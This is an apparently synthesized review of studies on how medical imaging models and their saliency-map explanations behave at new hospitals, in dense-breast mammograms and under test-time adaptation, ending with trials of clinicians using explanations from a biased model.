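In a removal test, the tester chooses what to take away and keeps everything else the same. When a hospital installs a model developed elsewhere, the scanners, views, patients and record-keeping all change at once. Observing the model there shows how it performs under the changes that occur in use, but makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

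Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, tried to separate the effects of changes in scans and changes in annotation on the accuracy of a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. Their data covered 53 patients from four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. They reweighted the original cases to resemble the new ones, estimated the model's accuracy if only the scans or only the annotation had changed, and divided the total loss between the two causes with Shapley values. At a new centre, the scans accounted for a loss of 6.5 per cent and the annotation for 2.6 per cent. With a new annotator, the figures were 1.6 and 7.4 per cent. All four estimates varied by more than their own size, and the two causes rarely change in complete isolation.

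A model can also lose the use of a feature when none of its values are missing. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examined a model that predicts hospital readmission and found that, at a second hospital, accuracy fell by 15.4 per cent in a subgroup that made up 41.8 per cent of the data. The two hospitals had extracted one column, the number of encounters, in different ways. After the researchers corrected the column, the drop was no longer significant. Blanking out columns one at a time would not have reproduced this failure, because the column contained plausible numbers.

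Patterns of missing values may not transfer between hospitals either. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) added information about which measurements staff recorded and when to models that predict death in intensive care. This improved predictions at the training hospital. In eICU, a database covering many hospitals, the AUROC fell from 0.819 to 0.818, and the added information helped in only 48 per cent of hospitals. The added information did improve predictions from models trained on eICU, both at eICU hospitals left out of training and at the first hospital. It still did so when the training set was cut to 7,762 patients, so the variety of hospitals may matter more than the number of patients.

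### One pair of models at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether explanations reveal a model's errors when it is used at a new hospital. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on the ChestX-ray14 dataset from the NIH Clinical Center. They tested both on held-out NIH patients, on CheXpert radiographs from Stanford and on VinDr-CXR radiographs from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of a radiograph with a possible finding counted as one decision, giving 303,768 decisions per model.

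| | NIH | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
| Findings with labels | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Median age, where recorded | 48 | 62 | 52 |
| Beam from front to back, where recorded | 38% | 84% | 0% |
| Source of labels | Radiology reports | Three or five radiologists | Five radiologists |

The direction of the X-ray beam alone can affect a model. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared four datasets using only back-to-front radiographs, to exclude this known source of differences. Chapagai and colleagues kept the differences in beam direction, age and labelling, so their study is closer to real use, but its results cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

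The models' ability to rank patients largely transferred. On the eight findings labelled at CheXpert, DenseNet-121's average AUROC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824, and the transformer's fell from 0.844 to 0.803. On the ten findings common enough to test in Hanoi, DenseNet-121's average rose from 0.829 to 0.893, and the transformer's rose from 0.817 to 0.886. The radiologists' labels there are cleaner than labels extracted from reports, which probably explains some of the rise.

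The decision thresholds, which the researchers had tuned at NIH, transferred badly to CheXpert. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4 per cent of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8 per cent (one of 121 cases) at CheXpert, where the transformer detected none. Both models still ranked oedema cases reasonably well, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.76. Other thresholds became more sensitive. The transformer detected 49.5 per cent of cases of collapsed lung tissue at NIH and 70.0 per cent at CheXpert.

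Oedema appeared in 17 per cent of radiographs at CheXpert and 2 per cent at NIH. This difference alone cannot explain the missed cases, because sensitivity is measured only in patients who have the condition. Scores for those patients must have fallen, whether because of the scanners, the views, the patients or a different definition of oedema. The right remedy depends on the cause. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), methods that correct for a change in how hospitals acquire images fail when the frequency of disease has changed. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds on a local sample before using a model.

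### Anatomical enrichment

To compare saliency maps between hospitals, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrates on the chest. Let $L(u)\ge 0$ be the attribution of pixel $u$, $\Omega$ the whole image, and $R$ the region around the lungs and heart. The anatomical enrichment of the map is

$$E=\frac{\sum_{u\in R}L(u)\,\big/\,\sum_{u\in\Omega}L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|},$$

the share of the attribution inside the region divided by the share of the image that the region covers. If the region covers half of the image and contains 80 per cent of the attribution, $E$ is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1.

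The measure is coarse, because a map that highlights the healthy lung scores as well as one that highlights the diseased lung. Dividing by the region's size also does not fully correct for how a hospital frames the chest. A map entirely inside the region scores 2 if the region fills half the image, but 1.67 if it fills 60 per cent.

When DenseNet-121 flagged a finding as present, its Grad-CAM maps were significantly less concentrated on the chest than at NIH for five of six findings at CheXpert and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. For an enlarged heart, the median enrichment fell from 1.94 at NIH to 1.71 at CheXpert. Averaging over different findings hid these declines, and the overall median was almost the same at all three sites, at about 1.6.

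Differences in the mix of findings concealed these shifts. At NIH, 22 per cent of the flags were for infiltration, a hazy shadow in the lung, which had a low median enrichment of 1.44. CheXpert has no label for infiltration, so its average leaves out those low values. This difference also seems to explain most of the transformer's apparent rise in enrichment at CheXpert, from 0.99 to 1.20, since five of the six findings compared there changed by less than 0.08. In Hanoi, four of the transformer's findings became less concentrated and two became more so.

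### Enrichment as a sign of errors

Between 47 and 66 per cent of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and site, so a warning on the doubtful ones would be useful. Chapagai and colleagues first tested enrichment alone and compared it with the model's margin, which is the distance in log-odds between its score and the threshold. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct flags from wrong ones.

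| Score | NIH | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet-121, enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| ViT-B/16, margin | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
| ViT-B/16, enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |

They then built an error detector from the margin and from the agreement between the model's outputs for a radiograph and its mirror image. They fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment. Adding enrichment changed the detector's AUROC for flags by −0.023 to +0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 at any site for either model.

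The largest drop in the detector's performance was for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, from 0.669 to 0.646. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong, given the other two measures, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often right. LIME and SHAP maps changed in the same direction, so Grad-CAM was not the cause.

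The relation reversed in Hanoi, but at NIH it had been barely distinguishable from none. Much of the reversal also came from the mix of findings. In Hanoi, infiltration again had the least concentrated maps of the findings compared, apart from pneumothorax. DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration 195 times there although only 58 radiographs showed it, so at least 70 per cent of those flags were wrong. Low enrichment could therefore predict an error simply because it was common among infiltration flags. Within single findings, the median AUROC of enrichment was only 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Noisy labels may also have contributed, since some of the "wrong" flags at NIH are probably real findings that the reports did not mention.

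Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi gave enrichment the right sign but still did not clearly improve results for flags. Local labels helped with missed findings, raising the detector's AUROC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of model and outside hospital. In those cases, a concentrated map often meant the model had found evidence but not enough to cross the threshold. A hospital with enough labelled cases to make use of this could also use them to correct the threshold.

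There is a mathematical reason to expect DenseNet-121's maps to help little in identifying false positives. The average value of its class activation map is the class score minus a constant, and Grad-CAM shows this map without the negative values. The map therefore shows where the evidence for the score lies, and a confident false positive has plenty of evidence, usually in the chest. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of the flags with the largest margins lowered the share of false positives from 56.6 to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50.3 per cent.

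### Stability as a warning signal

These results concern how plausible a map looks, which differs from attribution stability. Chapagai and colleagues compared different patients at different hospitals and did not test whether removing part of a radiograph changed its map. An unstable map for one patient might still indicate an error, as might disagreement between explanation methods, which was large in their data.

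The radiograph study is more informative about monitoring a whole hospital. *Explanation Shift* (2023) proposes monitoring the distribution of attributions, and found that changes in it are a better indicator that new data affect a model than changes in the model's outputs. But this method cannot predict a loss of accuracy without labels, because attributions do not show whether the relation between the features and the true outcome has changed. In the radiograph study, DenseNet-121's maps became less concentrated for several findings at both outside sites, but its average AUROC fell at one and rose at the other, so an alarm based on the maps would have been the same at both.

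Maps can also stay the same while predictions get worse. In *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) studied methods that adjust an installed model to a new hospital's unlabelled images. They ran 2,958 adaptations on tissue images, some from five hospital centres. One method, T3A, left the maps unchanged but lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.134. They also found 54 silent failures, in which the AUROC changed by less than 0.02 while the calibration error rose by more than 0.05. Of these, 51 came from T3A or LAME, another method that left the maps unchanged.

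The maps stay the same partly because T3A and LAME change how the network's output becomes a prediction, but not the main network, which the maps are computed from. Identical maps alongside changed predictions suggest that the maps explain the system before adjustment, so their stability means they are not faithful to the adjusted system. A hospital that adjusts a model in this way should compute explanations for the complete adjusted system.

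Prediction stability seems to be worse than confidence at detecting individual errors. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six mild changes to images, such as a small rotation, noise or blur, and measured how much each prediction changed. On unaltered test data, this consistency score detected errors less well than the model's confidence in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 0.057 lower on average, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

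They also prove why the two carry similar information. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the raw scores of the first and second classes, and $\Delta$ the list of changes in all the raw scores when the tester alters the image. The prediction can flip only if

$$\gamma\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2.$$

If the first class leads by 3 and the altered image moves the scores by a total distance of 2, no flip is possible, because the lead can shrink by at most $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83. Flips therefore require a small lead or a large movement, and the confidence already reflects the lead. Among images with similar leads, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

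The inequality holds for any change to the input, including a removal, but the experiments did not test removals. Hiding a lung moves the scores much more than a slight blur does, and the size of that movement might be more informative. Consistency did help where something had corrupted the confidence itself. Its AUROC for separating clean images from ones that an attacker had altered to fool the model was 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence.

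### Saliency maps in dense breasts

Explanations can also differ between patients at the same hospital. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do, so it can hide them. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tested whether saliency maps are worse for patients with dense breasts. He used 1,345 mammogram views of malignant lesions that radiologists had outlined, 632 of dense breasts and 713 of others. Three convolutional networks, none trained on that patient's images, classified each view. Their average AUROC across all benign and malignant views was lower for dense breasts.

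A map scored a hit if its highest point lay within 5 millimetres of the lesion. Grad-CAM hit 44 per cent of lesions in dense breasts and 58 per cent in others. Lesion size does not explain the gap, since a randomly placed point would hit slightly more often in dense breasts. Jaheen also measured the lesion's advantage over the rest of the breast in bits:

$$\lambda=\log_2\frac{\text{attribution per pixel in the lesion}}{\text{attribution per pixel in the rest of the breast}},$$

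with a small correction that keeps the value finite. At 1 bit, the lesion receives twice as much attribution per pixel as its surroundings. The table gives the value for dense breasts minus the value for others, so negative numbers mean worse maps in dense breasts.

| Method | Hits per 100 cancers | Adjusted for case mix | Lesion advantage (bits) | Adjusted for case mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
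| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Occlusion blurs one window of the image at a time and records how much the score falls. Adjusting for differences in case mix, such as the type and size of the lesions, removes about half or more of most gaps. The main difference in case mix is that calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks) made up 58.7 per cent of the malignant lesions in dense breasts, compared with 31.8 per cent in other breasts. Calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than solid masses. Multiplying that by the difference in their frequency gives about 0.49 bits, more than half of Grad-CAM's gap.

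Only occlusion had a statistically significant adjusted gap in bits, and that gap came mostly from one of the three networks. When Jaheen let the effect of case mix differ between the three methods, all three gaps were about −0.2 bits and none was significant.

The adjustment may also remove some of the effect of density. If dense tissue hides masses more than calcifications, radiologists will find a higher proportion of calcifications there because of the density. Adjusting only for breast size, view and a marker of the scanner or site left Grad-CAM with a gap of −0.51 bits. Patients receive the unadjusted maps, however, and the gap in practice may be larger, because the data include only views with a lesion that a radiologist had found, so they leave out cancers that dense tissue hid completely.

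A map that misses the lesion is not necessarily unfaithful, since the network may not have used the lesion. To check this, Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compared the fall in the score with the fall from filling other regions. Let $s$ be the calibrated malignancy score in log-odds, $D$ the lesion with a 5-millimetre margin, and $C_1,\dots,C_K$ up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The lesion-specific reliance is

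$$\text{LSR}=\bigl[s(x)-s(x_{-D})\bigr]-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[s(x)-s(x_{-C_k})\bigr].$$

If filling the lesion lowers the score by 0.9 and filling the other regions lowers it by 0.2 on average, the reliance is 0.7. This measure uses the same idea as Han and Kim's control region for heart ultrasound, but keeps the direction of the change.

Average reliance was 0.34 lower in dense breasts, and 0.24 lower after adjustment for case mix. The networks therefore seem to rely less on lesions in dense breasts. If so, some of the poorer maps accurately reflect poorer evidence. Another test, based on ROAD, also found that in at least 94 per cent of views the maps marked pixels the networks used.

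The difference in reliance is somewhat uncertain because of the removal rule. In a dense breast, the lesion is replaced with white tissue that may itself resemble a lesion, so the score could fall less even if the network relied on the lesion just as much. Using the same kind of fill tissue in dense and fatty breasts would help show whether reliance differs, but it would make some images less realistic.

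Comparing maps between groups is harder without outlines of the disease. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* audited a pneumonia classifier on equal numbers of men and women, using the same threshold for both. The classifier ranked men somewhat more accurately and gave them fewer false alarms. Jaheen points out that studies like this one, which lack outlines of each lesion, cannot show whether a difference between two groups' maps means that one group's maps are better.

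### Clinicians and a biased model

Faithful explanations might still protect patients if doctors notice when a model uses the wrong evidence. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues that tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw explanations with the model's predictions and 231 saw predictions alone.

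Clinicians used each patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest radiograph to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the patient's acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two cases without a model, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps over the radiograph.

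Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Predictions alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A useful benefit is therefore still possible, but even a 7.2-point reduction would leave more than a third of the harm.

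This test favoured the explanations. The biased model's maps highlighted bones, whose density reveals age, so clinicians had a visible reason to distrust the prediction, whereas in the three-site study the maps for wrong flags usually looked as plausible as those for correct ones. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Anatomical enrichment might also have missed the problem, because its region includes the spine between the lungs.

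The participants were not radiologists, who might read the maps better, but specialists in another study also gained little from maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions and 88.5 per cent when SmoothGrad maps were added to the predictions. The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice may account for some of it because the maps always came last.
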